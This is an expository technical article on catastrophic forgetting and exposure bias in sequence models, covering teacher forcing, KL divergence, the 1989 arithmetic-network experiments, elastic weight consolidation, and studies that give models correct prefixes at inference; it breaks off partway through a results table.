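# Catastrophic forgetting when a model is fine-tuned on its own predictions, and how correct prefixes at inference reveal it

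## How a sequence model is trained, how it generates, and what can go wrong

A sequence model, such as a translation system or chatbot, assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols, usually words. It generates text by predicting one word, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. Developers first train the model on text that people wrote. They may later fine-tune it, which means training it further on other material, sometimes including text the model itself produced. Any further training can damage abilities the model already had, and researchers call a large loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The loss is hard to see in ordinary output because the model also goes wrong when it continues from its own earlier mistakes. Supplying the correct preceding words at inference, when the trained model is in use, removes those mistakes from its input and shows how well it still predicts.

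### Predicting the next word

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given a prefix, the tokens that come before the one to predict, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole sentence is then the product of these conditional probabilities, by the chain rule:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

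For the sentence "I took a long walk", a model might give "I" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "took" 0.1 after "I", "a" 0.5 after "I took", "long" 0.1 after "I took a", and "walk" 0.4 after "I took a long". The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these, 0.0004. A translation model works the same way, except that each probability also depends on the source sentence.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, which in current systems number from billions to trillions, so that human sentences become more probable. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative of that sum:

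$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

For the walk sentence, the five terms are 1.61, 2.30, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.92, which add up to a loss of 7.82. The loss would be zero if the model had assigned every word a probability of 1. The training program computes the loss on a small random batch of text, calculates how each parameter affects that loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats.

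Developers now usually train models in stages, which *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes. Pretraining applies the loss to a large general corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the fixed examples with the model's own outputs and trains the model to increase their average reward, such as a reward for solving a problem correctly. SFT and RL both train the model further, so either can cause forgetting.

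### One sentence with and without the correct prefix

Every prefix in the loss above comes from the human sentence. Even if the model would have guessed another word after "I took", the training program supplies "I took a" at the next step. This is called teacher forcing. When the model is in use, there is no human sentence to supply the prefixes, so the model picks a word, appends it to the prefix and predicts the next word from the longer prefix. This is called free-running generation.

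Suppose a translation model receives a sentence that a human translated as "I took a long walk", and the model makes one early mistake, choosing "long" instead of "a" as the third word.

| Step | Prefix under teacher forcing | Prediction | Prefix in free-running generation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | I | (none) | I |
| 2 | I | took | I | took |
| 3 | I took | long | I took | long |
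| 4 | I took a | long | I took long | time |
| 5 | I took a long | walk | I took long time | ago |

The model makes the same mistake at step 3 in both cases. Under teacher forcing, only that word is wrong, because the correct "a" replaces it before step 4. In free-running generation, the mistake stays in the prefix. People rarely write "I took long", so the model has had little training in how to continue it, and it turns one error into three by producing a familiar phrase unrelated to the source sentence.

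In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch between training on human prefixes and generating from the model's own "exposure bias". The term covers steps 4 and 5 but not step 3, where the model erred on a good prefix. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the situation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but the positions are ones a novice will rarely reach. The problem persists in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) treats it as a weakness of small models trained on a larger model's solutions.

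Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, questions whether teacher forcing is at fault, since training on correct prefixes follows directly from the chain rule and the aim of making human text probable. On this view, exposure bias is a failure to generalise to unfamiliar prefixes, and the remedy is better generalisation. Schmidt also notes that past words matter less in translation, where the source sentence remains available even when the output is poor. This objection concerns how to cure exposure bias more than how to measure it. Whatever the cause, a model can be good at continuing human text and poor at continuing its own, and one can test the two separately.

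### Comparing texts and comparing probabilities

Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a human reference. If the output is "I took a walk" and the reference is "I took a long walk", all four single words match, and so do two of the three pairs ("I took" and "took a", but not "a walk"). BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions, normally for sequences of one to four words, and applies a penalty when the output is shorter than the reference. With single words and pairs alone, this output would score about 64. The full version would give it zero because its only four-word sequence has no match, so researchers pool the counts over a whole test set. A word counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so "walk walk walk walk" counts as only one match.

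BLEU has been the standard measure of machine translation for over two decades, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), so new results can be compared with old ones. But it is a crude measure, because it penalizes good paraphrases for using different words. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison of metrics which concluded that word-overlap scores agree poorly with human ratings.

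KL divergence compares probability distributions instead of finished texts. Let $p$ be the distribution to match, such as that of the next word in human writing, and $q$ the model's. There are two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i(\log p_i-\log q_i)$$

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i(\log q_i-\log p_i)$$

*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) points out that the names "forward" and "reverse" depend on $p$ staying fixed while training changes $q$. Both divergences are zero when the distributions are equal, but otherwise they can differ a good deal. Suppose that after "I took a" people write "long" half the time and "short" half the time, while the model gives "long" 0.99 and "short" 0.01. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. As the model's probability for "short" falls towards zero,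 the forward divergence grows without limit, but the reverse never passes 0.69. If the two distributions are swapped, so that people almost always write "long" and the model gives each word 0.5, the forward divergence is 0.64 and the reverse is 1.61. Forward KL thus penalizes a model mainly for leaving out what people write, and reverse KL for producing what people do not. When a model cannot match the target exactly, forward KL tends to spread it over all the common options (mode-covering), while reverse KL often concentrates it on a few (mode-seeking).

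SFT minimises forward KL because the forward divergence from the corpus to the model equals the average training loss minus the entropy of the corpus, which does not depend on the model (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). RL, in the common form that penalises departure from the starting model, minimises reverse KL to an ideal model that balances reward against that penalty. The practical difference, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that forward KL uses samples from the target distribution, while reverse KL uses samples from the model being trained.

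A mode-covering loss rewards coverage only of the text in the current training set, so it doesn't protect old abilities that the set doesn't exercise. If the fine-tuning examples contain no French, nothing in the loss stops the model's French from getting worse.

### Forgetting, and why output quality cannot identify it

Catastrophic forgetting appears as a drop in performance on the original data, or on tasks the model could already do, after training on something else. The new training changes parameters that the old ability depended on. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the new training. If accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent on one such task and from 50 to 46 per cent on another, the average drop is 7 points.

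Accuracy of this kind normally comes from free-running generation, as does ordinary BLEU, and there the trouble starts. The score can fall because the model now predicts worse from good prefixes, or because it now recovers worse from its own slips. To pull the two apart, *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure that Arora and colleagues had proposed in 2022. It applies to a student model trained to imitate a teacher model. Let $\epsilon(l)$ be the student's average divergence from the teacher per step, over $l$ steps, when every prefix is correct, meaning here that the teacher wrote it. Let $R(l)$ be the total divergence when the student continues its own text. Without exposure bias the total would be $l\,\epsilon(l)$, so the excess, as a percentage, is

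$$\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}\times 100$$

Some invented figures for 20-word outputs show what a single score conceals. Models A, B and C are three possible results of further training.

| | Error per step, correct prefixes | Total expected from that | Total in free-running generation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Model A | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 110% |
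| Model B | 0.07 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 50% |
| Model C | 0.07 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7% |

A and B produce equally poor output for different reasons. A still predicts from correct prefixes as well as it did before the extra training, but it has become less tolerant of its own errors. B has forgotten, so it predicts less well from correct prefixes. C has lost the same skill as B, but its output is as good as before because it has also become more tolerant of its own errors.

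*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) subtracts the two totals instead of dividing them. By this measure, B's exposure bias has grown from 0.5 to 0.7, though its percentage is unchanged. The size of exposure bias therefore depends partly on the formula, but the first column, where forgetting is visible, does not. *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (Korakakis and Vlachos, 2021) describes a test for forgetting in which both the original and the further-trained model are given the correct prefixes. If nothing has been forgotten, their outputs should be of similar quality.

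### Predictions as input and predictions as target

A model's own words can enter further training in two places, and the consequences need not be alike. They can serve as input, while the word to learn still comes from a person. Ranzato and colleagues give an example with the walk sentence, in a case where the model has left out "long":

> Self-generated prefix: I took a walk  
> Human target: walk

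The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so the training program raises the probability of "walk" even though the model has just written that word. This trains the model on imperfect prefixes, but the targets may not fit them. Scheduled sampling works this way, using a random mixture of correct and self-generated prefixes.

The model's words can also be the thing to learn:

> Prefix: I took a  
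> Self-generated target: walk

Here the model wrote "I took a walk" by itself, and the training program treats the sentence as if a person had written it. The prefix and target are consistent with each other because both come from the same text. Training still uses teacher forcing, but with the model's old output in place of the human sentence. The human correction is gone, so if omitting "long" was a mistake, training now makes that mistake more likely.

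Training data is on-policy if it is sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from a person, another model or an older version. For example, a model learns from on-policy data when it answers "20" to "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and a grader marks the answer wrong, and from off-policy data when it trains on a textbook solution ending in "14". The terms don't specify whether the text is input or target. In on-policy distillation, the method that Thinking Machines recommends, the student model writes the text and a stronger model scores each token, so the student supplies the prefixes and the stronger model supplies the standard to match.

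Training a model on its own unfiltered output produces no change on average, because the gradient of forward KL with respect to the model's raw scores is $q-p$, which is zero when the target distribution is the model's own. But word frequencies in a finite batch can differ from the model's probabilities. If a model is evenly split between "long" and "short", and ten samples contain six of one and four of the other, training on them shifts the model towards the more frequent word. The updated model then differs slightly from the one that generated the samples, and Thinking Machines argues that as these updates accumulate, training on the model's own text gradually becomes off-policy. When developers keep only the correct answers, as Chen and colleagues do in one of their comparisons, the target differs from the model's own distribution by design, so the average update is no longer zero.

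## The 1989 arithmetic experiments and why networks forget

Researchers usually trace the study of catastrophic forgetting to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. Connectionist networks were small neural networks that psychologists used as models of human learning and memory. McCloskey and Cohen taught one to add, starting with sums that contain a one and then moving on to sums that contain a two, roughly as a child might learn. As the network learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first.

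### Seventeen ones, then seventeen twos

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network, which had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, each of which held a number. Twelve input units represented each of the two digits, and four represented the operation. Twelve output units gave the tens digit of the answer, and the other twelve gave the ones digit. Every input unit was connected to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit to every output unit, for a total of 2,600 connections. Each connection multiplied the number passing through it by a weight, and training adjusted the weights. Each digit turned on three neighbouring units of its twelve, so 3 and 4 shared two active units, and 3 and 5 shared one.

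The first training set contained 17 sums, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9. McCloskey and Cohen ran through them in random order until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes. Then they trained the same network on 17 sums that included a 2, 2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2, and kept testing it on the first set. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the right sum than to any other number. Hetherington and Seidenberg report the scores after one and two passes, and the psychologist Robert French gives the later scores in a review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999).

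| Passes through the twos | Ones answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 30% |
| about 5 | 20% |
| about 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 0% |

Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication used two sets of 16 sums with no overlap. The average number of first-set sums the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one training pass through the second set, and to 2.8 after five.

When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the sums together in random order, the network learned them without trouble. It therefore had room for both sets, and the order of training caused the loss. People forgot more gradually in an experiment by Barnes and Underwood that French describes. Volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot the old pairs abruptly.

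A network could score zero on the ones and still retain some trace of them. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained their network on the ones, then on the twos, and then on a mixture of the ones and new sums with threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5 to 86.3 per cent after three passes through the mixture, and to 97.5 per cent after five. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, although the two sets were equally hard for an untrained network. French reports that later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

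### Shared weights

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in a recognition task. The networks studied items one after another and quickly forgot ones they had learned well. As training went on, they could also become worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people normally improve with study.

*The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) attributes nearly all the loss in Ratcliff's first series of simulations to hidden units that were active for both old and new items. About half the hidden units respond to any given item, so two items almost always share several. Murre calculates that two shared units can be enough to erase nearly everything the network learned about the earlier item. In Murre's own simulations, networks that learned ten random patterns one at a time later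 reproduced the early ones worse than an untrained network would.

The overlap also makes networks useful. Because each weight contributes to many answers, what a network learns from one example carries over to similar ones. In his review, French calls the resulting trade-off between learning new things and keeping old ones the stability–plasticity problem. Early remedies mostly reduced the overlap, for instance by letting fewer hidden units respond to each item. They reduced forgetting, but French notes that networks with such sparse responses could generalise less well.

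### When two gradients conflict

A model with two parameters is enough to show the mechanism. Let its output be $ax_1+bx_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs and $a$ and $b$ the parameters. The old task is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), and the new task is to answer 3 when they are (1, 0). With half the squared error as the loss,

$$L_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2,\qquad L_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12(a-3)^2$$

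Suppose training on the old task ended at $a=1$ and $b=1$, where the old loss is zero. Training now continues on the new task alone. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The new loss doesn't depend on $b$, so only $a$ changes. With a step size of 0.5, the losses change as follows.

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | New loss | Old loss |
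|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The model now answers 4 to the old question instead of 2. Setting $a=3$ and $b=-1$ would solve both tasks, and training on both examples together would find those values, because the loss on the old example would push $b$ down as $a$ went up. Training on the new example alone leaves $b$ unchanged.

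For a small step of size $\eta$ on the new task, the old loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

where the dot stands for multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, the step helps both tasks. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the old loss rises. After step 1 the old gradient is (1, 1) and the new one is (−1, 0), which gives −1, so the formula predicts that step 2 will raise the old loss by 0.5. The actual rise is 0.625, because the loss curves upwards. For step 1 the formula predicts no change at all, since the old gradient is zero at the old minimum. The whole rise of 0.5 in that step comes from curvature. A method that protects the old task from the start therefore has to take curvature into account.

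The conflict would vanish if the old inputs were (0, 1), because the old answer would then depend only on $b$. The arithmetic network's inputs were not separated in this way, since 1+3 and 2+3 activate the same input units for the 3 and the plus sign. Training on one sum therefore changes weights that affect the answer to the other.

### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) at the AI company DeepMind. It adds an approximation of the old loss to the new one, so that training can take account of the old task without the old data. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameter values at the end of the old training. Near that point, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

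$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*)+g^\top(\theta-\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The first term is constant, so it has no effect on training. The second is zero because the gradient $g$ is zero at a minimum. Only the third term remains. Its Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the loss curves.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For the 2,600 weights of the arithmetic network that is 6.76 million entries, and for a model with a billion parameters it is a billion billion. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one entry per parameter, and estimates it with the Fisher information. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition:

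$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

To estimate $F_i$, one takes an input $x$ from the old data and draws an answer $y$ from the model's own probabilities. One then calculates how fast the log-probability of $y$ changes as parameter $i$ changes, squares the result, and averages the squares over many inputs and answers. If the parameter hardly affects the model's predictions on the old data, $F_i$ is close to zero.

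This needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already calculates. It can stand in for the second derivatives near a minimum, provided that the model predicts the old task almost perfectly, an assumption that Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out. The loss for the new training is then

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

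where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that hold the parameters near their old values, with stiffer springs for the more important ones. They also derive it from Bayes' rule. What the old data revealed about the parameters becomes the prior for the new task, and EWC approximates that prior by a normal distribution around $\theta^*$, narrowest for the parameters with the largest $F_i$.

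Suppose two parameters have importances of 10 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Moving the important one by 1 raises the estimated old loss by ½ × 10 × 1² = 5. Moving the other by 1 raises it by only 0.05. If the new task requires the sum of the two parameters to rise by 1, moving the unimportant one by 0.99 and the important one by 0.01 raises the estimated old loss least, by about 0.05. Moving each by 0.5 would raise it by 1.26. A uniform penalty, which weights all parameters equally, would lead to that equal split.

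Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the two penalties on images of handwritten digits. Each task used the same images with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order, so the network needed a new solution for each. With no penalty, the network forgot the first task while learning the second. A uniform penalty preserved much more of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, it learned the second task well and retained the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with scrambled and rotated digits in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They, too, found that the network forgot much less with EWC than with no penalty, though it learned new tasks slightly less well.

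### Where the approximation fails

Keeping only the diagonal discards information about how parameters can compensate for one another. In the two-parameter model above, all four entries of the Hessian are 1. With the full Hessian, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\Delta a+\Delta b)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the change from the old value. It is zero whenever $b$ falls by as much as $a$ rises, so training can reach $a=3$ and $b=-1$ and solve both tasks. The diagonal penalty is $\tfrac12(\Delta a^2+\Delta b^2)$, which penalizes any change in $b$, even one that would restore the old answer. With $\lambda=1$, training stops at $a=2$ and $b=1$, where both losses are 0.5.

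The estimates can also be wrong in the other direction, by leaving important parameters unprotected. To test this, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play an Atari video game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger in weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the values were informative about importance. But noise restricted to changes that should not have affected the output, according to the Fisher information, did as much damage as the noise scaled to the Fisher values. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant, and suggested this was one reason an EWC network trained on ten games in sequence scored lower than ten separate networks. The EWC network still did far better than a network without EWC, which never learned to play more than one game at a time.

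Such errors arise partly because the Fisher information describes only the immediate surroundings of the old solution. If a model gives a yes-or-no answer with probability $p$, the Fisher information for its raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99 per cent sure. A parameter behind a very confident answer can therefore look unimportant, even though a large enough change to it would reverse the answer. A smooth quadratic curve also cannot represent the "weight cliffs" that French describes, where a small change in the weights ruins earlier learning.

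Results also depend on how researchers calculate the Fisher information. van de Ven compared five methods on small photographs from ten categories, split into five tasks of two categories each. Average accuracy after the last task was 69.5 per cent without EWC and 84.9 per cent with an exact calculation. With a common shortcut that squares the gradient of a whole batch of examples at once, it was 83.4 per cent. The differences between methods are small compared with the gain from using EWC. But on a simpler set of digit images, the shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did, so a value copied from another experiment may protect the old task far too weakly or too strongly. The exact method calculates a separate gradient for every possible answer, which is easy with two categories but takes far more computation with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of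 tokens. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) adds a step called logits reversal to make the importance estimates more accurate.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest adding a separate penalty for each earlier task, centred on the parameter values at the end of that task. Huszár shows that, from the third task on, this counts the earliest tasks more than once. Suppose a model has a single parameter whose best value is 0 for task A and 4 for task B, with an importance of 1 for each. Training on A ends at 0, and training on B with the penalty for A ends at 2, the best compromise. During task C, the parameter should therefore be held near 2. But separate penalties centred on 0 and 2 together pull it towards 1, which counts task A twice because the value 2 already reflects it. Huszár instead proposes a single penalty centred on the latest values, with the importances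 of all earlier tasks added together. Researchers may not notice the bias in practice, since tuning $\lambda$ for each task can partly offset it.

### From arithmetic to large language models

The arithmetic network forgot all 17 addition facts involving one within 15 training passes. Fine-tuning a large language model usually partly damages many abilities, so Chen and colleagues average results over several tasks.

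Pretraining may explain part of the difference. French describes experiments in which McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. The network then learned new examples without catastrophic forgetting, because they resembled what it had already learned and required little change. A language model's pretraining is similar but much larger. By the same reasoning, the model should be most at risk of forgetting when the new material is unlike anything in its pretraining.

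The old task is also harder to define for a pretrained language model. McCloskey and Cohen could test every sum their network had learned, and the image benchmarks that van de Ven used in 2025 still consist of separate tasks with known boundaries. Pretraining, however, mixes thousands of abilities without labels, and developers can test only some of them. EWC has the same limitation, because its importances depend on the text used to calculate them. If that text contains no Finnish, a parameter that matters only for Finnish will look unimportant. In scheduled sampling, to which Korakakis and Vlachos applied EWC, the old and new tasks differ only in their prefixes, since both require the model to predict the words a person wrote.

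The 1989 network gave its whole answer in one step, so if it got 1+3 wrong after learning the twos, it had forgotten the sum. A language model continues from its own output, so a wrong answer is equally clear evidence of forgetting only if the model had the correct prefix at every step.

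## Giving models the correct preceding words at inference: experiments on translation and open-ended text

Researchers give models correct prefixes at inference both to look for forgetting and to measure exposure bias. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) used teacher forcing at inference to study translation errors in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*. Later experiments on open-ended text gave conflicting results about how serious exposure bias is.

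### Translating from both ends

Translation systems of the time tended to translate the beginning of a sentence better than the end. The usual explanation was error propagation, in which a wrong word in the prefix makes later words more likely to be wrong. If that were the whole explanation, a system that wrote its translations backwards should do better on the end.

Wu and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, to translate German to English, English to German and English to Chinese. For each language pair, they trained one model to write from left to right and another, using reversed target sentences, to write the last word first. The left half of the sentence scored higher in every case, even when the model wrote it last.

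They then repeated the test with correct prefixes taken from the human translation. The output is a string of separate guesses rather than a usable translation. In the earlier walk example, the guesses would read "I took long long walk", while free-running generation would produce "I took long time ago". BLEU computed on only single words and word pairs would be about 63 for the guesses and 39 for the free-running output.

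To score the halves separately, Wu and colleagues removed the final full stop, which is easy to predict, and cut each output in the middle. They compared each half with the whole reference sentence. BLEU penalises short outputs, so these scores are far below those for full sentences, which ranged from 20 to 31. Each cell below gives the score in free-running generation, the score with correct prefixes, and the gain.

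| Direction | Languages | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | German–English | 10.17 → 10.71 (+0.54) | 8.39 → 9.25 (+0.86) |
| Left to right | English–German | 7.90 → 9.43 (+1.53) | 6.60 → 8.36 (+1.76) |
| Left to right | English–Chinese | 7.41 → 9.11 (+1.70) | 5.91 → 8.55 (+2.64) |
| Right to left | German–English | 9.41 → 10.41 (+1.00) | 7.83 → 8.45 (+0.62) |
| Right to left | English–German | 7.11 → 10.71 (+3.60) | 6.45 → 8.37 (+1.92) |
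| Right to left | English–Chinese | 7.01 → 9.83 (+2.82) | 5.77 → 7.54 (+1.77) |

Replacing a model's mistakes with correct words improved the half it wrote second more than the half it wrote first in all six cases. For the right-to-left models the second-written half was the left one, so the larger gain follows the order of writing and has nothing to do with sentence endings. This shows that errors propagate. If the mistakes did harm that didn't build up, both halves should gain about equally, and if they did no harm, replacing them would change nothing.

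With correct prefixes, no error can propagate, yet the left half still scored higher. In left-to-right translation, its lead shrank from 1.50 to 0.56 for Chinese and only from 1.30 to 1.07 for German. In the right-to-left models the lead grew, from 0.66 to 2.34 for German, because propagated errors had lowered the score of the half that was easier to predict.

Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to grammar. English is a right-branching language, in which the main subject usually comes first and the modifiers follow. Japanese is left-branching and puts the modifiers first. When they translated English into Japanese, the right half scored higher in both generation directions, with and without correct prefixes. Word statistics fit this explanation. In the English training sentences, the average probability of a word given the one before it was 0.137 in the left half and 0.092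 in the right. In Japanese it was 0.082 and 0.086. In Turkish, another left-branching language, the two causes have opposite effects. The left half scored higher in free-running generation from left to right, but with correct prefixes the right half scored higher, 7.96 to 7.44. The grammatical explanation rests on a correlation across five target languages, one of which, Chinese, has a mixed structure, but the evidence for some second cause doesn't depend on that explanation.

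The gains in the table probably overstate the harm from propagated errors. A free-running model that writes "I went for a long walk" has made no mistake, but its BLEU score drops because the reference has "I took". Correct prefixes remove the model's errors, but they also keep it to the reference's wording. Free-running output can also diverge more from the reference later in the sentence, which could explain part of the larger gain in the second half. This matters less when researchers compare two models that are both given correct prefixes, as Korakakis and Vlachos later did after scheduled sampling, because both models get the same help.

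### Continuing Wikipedia articles

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that exposure bias does very little damage when a model continues a story or an article. It would be expected to do more damage there than in translation, because the model has no source sentence to guide it and usually writes more. The 2019 preprint of this work, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, describes the experiments in detail.

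A 16-layer Transformer, trained on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing only, continued four kinds of prefix: real article text, its own output, real text with the words shuffled, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary. With 100-word prefixes, its continuations of real text and of its own output showed no noticeable difference. The model also recovered from shuffled prefixes. After a scrambled biography of the air force officer Frank Headlam, which ended in "Air Marshal against West April July", it produced a grammatical passage about who replaced Headlam in October 1942. After random words, its text still had basic sentence structure.

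To put numbers on this, He and colleagues defined two ratios. Let $S$ be a quality or diversity score, such as BLEU, for the 20 words that the model writes after a prefix. Let $D$ be the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next word and the true ones. Then

$$\text{EB-M}=\frac{S(\text{data prefixes})}{S(\text{model prefixes})},\qquad \text{EB-C}=\frac{D(\text{model prefixes})}{D(\text{data prefixes})}$$

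where

$$D(H)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim H}\big[d\big(P_M(\cdot\mid w),\,P_D(\cdot\mid w)\big)\big]$$

Here $w$ is a prefix of kind $H$, $P_M$ is the model's distribution, $P_D$ is the true one, and $d$ is the distance between them. Both ratios exceed 1 if the model does worse after its own text. EB-M ("marginal") measures the quality of the new words alone, while EB-C ("conditional") also takes into account whether they fit the prefix.

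He and colleagues illustrate EB-C with a language of two letters, A and B, in which all two-letter sequences are equally common. Suppose a model starts with A 90 per cent of the time, and its prediction of the second letter is off by a distance of 0.4 after A but correct after B. Half of the data prefixes are A, so $D$ is 0.2 for data prefixes. It is 0.36 for the model's own prefixes, so EB-C is 0.36/0.2 = 1.8. They argue that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model, because if it predicts well after B, then B was probably common in its training data, and it should have learned to start with B more often too.

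EB-C requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for human writing. He and colleagues therefore used their 16-layer model as the source of "true" text and trained a 4-layer model on samples from it. The ranges below cover prefixes of 20 to 60 words. The distance for EB-C is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with an upper limit.

| Ratio | Model's own prefixes | Shuffled prefixes |
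|---|---|---|
| EB-M (BLEU) | 0.998–1.003 | 1.059–1.102 |
| EB-C (Jensen–Shannon) | 1.011–1.027 | 1.869–1.886 |

With the model's own prefixes, neither ratio rose as the prefix grew longer, and prefixes of 80 or 100 words gave similar results. Scores from paid raters were consistent with this. On a scale from 0 to 5, continuations averaged 3.61 for quality after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own. They averaged 3.93 and 3.80 for how well they fitted the context.

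In a further test, He and colleagues shuffled the prefix and let the model write for a while before measuring the damage. The longer the model wrote, the less damage remained. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it offsets exposure bias, so that small errors fade before they accumulate.

The EB-M result is weaker evidence than it looks. Scrambling every word of the prefix lowers the score by only 6 to 10 per cent, so the measure could miss a moderate effect. EB-C is far more sensitive to scrambling, and it still shows only 1 to 3 per cent more error after the model's own text than after real text. But the 4-layer model predicted poorly even on real Wikipedia text. Its perplexity there, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was 84, against 24 for the model it learned from. EB-C divides by the error after good prefixes, so when that error is large, the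 additional error from bad prefixes can look small. He and colleagues also point out that a model that ignores its prefix would pass their tests, since a bad prefix would not change its predictions.

The ratio does vary with how a model was trained. ScratchGAN was trained without teacher forcing, to produce text that a second network could not tell from real text. Its EB-C was mostly below 1, meaning that it predicted better after its own text than after real text, although its output was worse overall.

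### Error accumulation as an imitation problem

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treat text generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. If the task were chess, the prefix would be the position on the board and the next word would be the expert's move.

This let them borrow a known result about imitation learning. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per step on the expert's prefixes, $T$ the length of the text and $R$ the total error in free-running generation. Then

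$$T\epsilon\;\le\;R\;\le\;T^2\epsilon$$

The total is at its lower limit when each error affects only its own step, and at its upper limit when an error causes errors at every later step. With an error of 0.05 per step and 20 steps, these limits are 1 and 20. Doubling the length doubles the lower limit but quadruples the upper one, so how $R$ grows with length shows whether errors accumulate.

Arora and colleagues tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave it 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia as the expert. The total error, relative to the error per step, grew almost with the square of the length. For several ways of choosing the next word, they also calculated the excess over $T\epsilon$ as a percentage, the measure that *DistillLens* later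 used.

| Method of choosing words | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, five candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
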